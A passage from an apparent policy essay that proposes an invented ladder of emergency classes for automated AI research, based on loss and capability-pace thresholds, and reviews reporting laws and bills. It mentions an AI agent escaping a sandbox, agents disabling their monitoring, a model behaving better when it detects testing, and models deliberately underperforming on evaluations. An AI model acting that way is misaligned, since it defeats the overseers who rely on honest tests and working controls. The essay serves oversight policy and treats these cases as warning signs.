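A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss also failed to reflect capability gains at OpenAI for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that it barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart.

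Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much this matters, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, index scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On this estimate, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies, which might put more effort into reinforcement learning if pretraining were ruled out.

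Kaplan's second objection is that a company could worsen its loss while giving up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. It could change the last phase of pretraining or use a different training objective, then recover the lost performance through reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues gave the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be very capable, but its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. Loss can also mislead without any cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) showed mathematically that the more accurate model does not always score better on this measure, because the score also depends on how confident the model is.

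Finally, Kaplan worried that a limit would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models with similar later training, misbehavior scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This is thin evidence for the claim because, as Kaplan acknowledged, the largest model was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed.

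Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how involved people remain. This is a better use of loss, which is available before reinforcement learning begins and so could serve as a threshold for the lowest class, where a false alarm does little harm. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss alone if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because a flawed standard could improve over time.

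### An illustrative ladder for automated AI research

The following scheme is invented. It shows what fixed thresholds might look like and what could go wrong with them. It measures pace as

R = index points gained in the last six months ÷ 8

The 8 comes from Anthropic's earlier rate of about 16 points a year. Its Sonnet models went from 130 points in June 2024 to 140.5 in February 2025.

| Class | Initiating condition | EAL (any one is enough) | Action |
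|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Pretraining is improving unusually fast | Loss on a shared text falls by a full year's normal amount within six months | Notify the regulator and test the best model every month |
| Alert | Models are improving unusually fast | R above 1.5 in two monthly results in a row | Give outside evaluators full access; tighten protection of the model files |
| Site Area Emergency | Progress has doubled, or control of research agents is weakening | R above 2 twice in a row; R impossible to determine for two months; or an agent escapes the system confining it | Keep new models out of research for 14 days while evaluators test them; regulator prepares an order to stop |
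| General Emergency | People can no longer oversee the research | R above 4 twice in a row; or agents disable their monitoring and staff cannot restore it within an hour | Stop AI agents' work on new models; government decides what other companies must do |

The trigger for an undetermined R is modeled on the nuclear threshold for an unreadable water level, and the trigger for an escaped agent is modeled on the threshold for attackers inside the fence. The 14-day wait is a version of a pause that Kaplan supports between finishing a model and using it for research.

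Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argued that the share of development work that AI does deserves as much attention as the usual scores. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a way to track that share, along with the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. The ladder leaves out this share because companies could count it in too many ways, but it would be a useful addition once they agreed on a method.

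### Would 2026 have set it off?

Two companies would probably have reached an emergency action level. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between March 2023 and February 2025, about 0.018 a year. Counting an unreleased model, it then fell by 0.019 between April and September 2026, a drop that would have been an Unusual Event.

The Alert and the Site Area Emergency are harder to separate. Anthropic's best internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, according to 机器之心, compared with 4 at the reference rate. If they kept that up for six months, R would be about 2.6, a Site Area Emergency. METR's estimate of 1.9, which used a different baseline and a longer period, would make it an Alert. A scheme therefore has to fix the baseline in advance, so that nobody can pick one afterward to get the emergency class they want.

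After one of its agents escaped a sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, by the company's own account. Under the ladder, that escape would have been a Site Area Emergency, with no calculation needed. The company went further than the ladder requires, but nobody had told outsiders beforehand what an escape would lead to.

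### False alarms, missed cases and gaming

Suppose each index score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The gain between two scores then has a standard error of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points. If a model normally gains 8 points in six months and an Alert requires a gain of 12, an upward error of 4 points would cause a false Alert. Errors at least that large occur about 3% of the time, so a company that declared an Alert on a single monthly result would have a false one in almost one year out of three. Requiring two consecutive results of 12 or more reduces this to about 1% a year if the errors are independent. The errors won't be independent if evaluators give the same model the same questions, so the second test needs new ones.

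R can also rise because a company has bought more computers. Unlike Anthropic's threshold, the ladder applies whatever the cause, which the evaluators can look for after the Alert.

I worry more about missed cases after the first year, when someone will want to update the reference rate. If the reference moved forward every six months, a company whose pace rose by 40% each time would never reach 1.5, even though its pace nearly doubled in a year. The tests behind the index could also saturate, and the rule for an undetermined R covers this only if evaluators admit that their tests no longer work.

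A company that wanted to avoid declaring an emergency could withhold its best model from evaluators or call it an unfinished experiment. This would be harder if evaluators tested any model that staff use for research. Kaplan argued that a company could lower its index score only by making a worse product or by lying, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie than a harmless-looking change to pretraining. Rules about the company's conduct would not solve the separate problem of a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

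### Incident reports and the bills in Congress

Reporting deadlines in existing laws mostly start after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

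California's definition of an incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception case is the closest the law comes to a warning sign. A sandbox escape that hurt nobody and involved no deception might not qualify. A model's ability to do all of a company's research would not qualify by itself. Large developers must send California regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but no test result triggers those summaries.

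Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less, including some that were the most capable of their time. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would help for a while. But Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the same computing power yields different amounts of ability depending on the kind of training, with reasoning training as the main example.

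The bills before Congress would add more of the missing parts. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. For automated research this may come too late, because a company can use a model internally without ever releasing it.
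- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest to a capability trigger, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### If the danger builds over months

A reactor can go from normal operation to a damaged core in hours, while AI abilities usually grow over months. One argument against fixed thresholds is that this slower pace gives a company time to think, so a threshold would only replace careful judgment with a crude number.

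The slower pace is a good reason for longer deadlines, and the ladder allows days instead of minutes, but a deadline is still needed. Anthropic may have declared almost four months late, and some abilities appear abruptly, as in the UK institute's hardest cyber test. Companies may also have little time to settle the details. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

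### If nobody has agreed what to do

A more serious difficulty is that nobody has agreed on an AI equivalent of the sheltering or evacuation that follows a General Emergency at a nuclear plant. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for international action in June 2026, and OpenAI wanted a body that could help slow development "when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Companies have since promised in a White House accord to establish safety standards. Neither step specifies what a regulator should do immediately after an emergency is declared.

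This objection is strong against the highest classes but weak against the rest. Notifying a regulator, opening the company to evaluators and securing model files require no treaty. Companies have also shown that they can pause. Besides OpenAI's stop in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. But companies have no agreement about when to pause. One that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, so the higher classes would need to bind several companies at once.

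Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies keep finding better training methods during a pause, they could catch up very quickly when it ends, and anyone who stole those methods could use them before then. A General Emergency would therefore need a plan for ending the pause and rules for what research may continue during it.

### If thresholds discourage measurement

A company that must act on a bad test result has an incentive to test less often, choose easier tests, or stop publishing the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have just released.

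An AI regulator could borrow the NRC's approach to mistakes in drills by requiring a test after every major training step and treating a missed test, but not a high score, as a violation. The rule that an unknown R is a Site Area Emergency would also give companies a reason to measure R. But the rule could penalize a company whose evaluators had merely run out of good tests, so the regulator would need to keep new ones ready.

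A company might hide a result that would stop its main project. It has much less to gain from hiding one if the first response is mild, such as a phone call and a monthly test.
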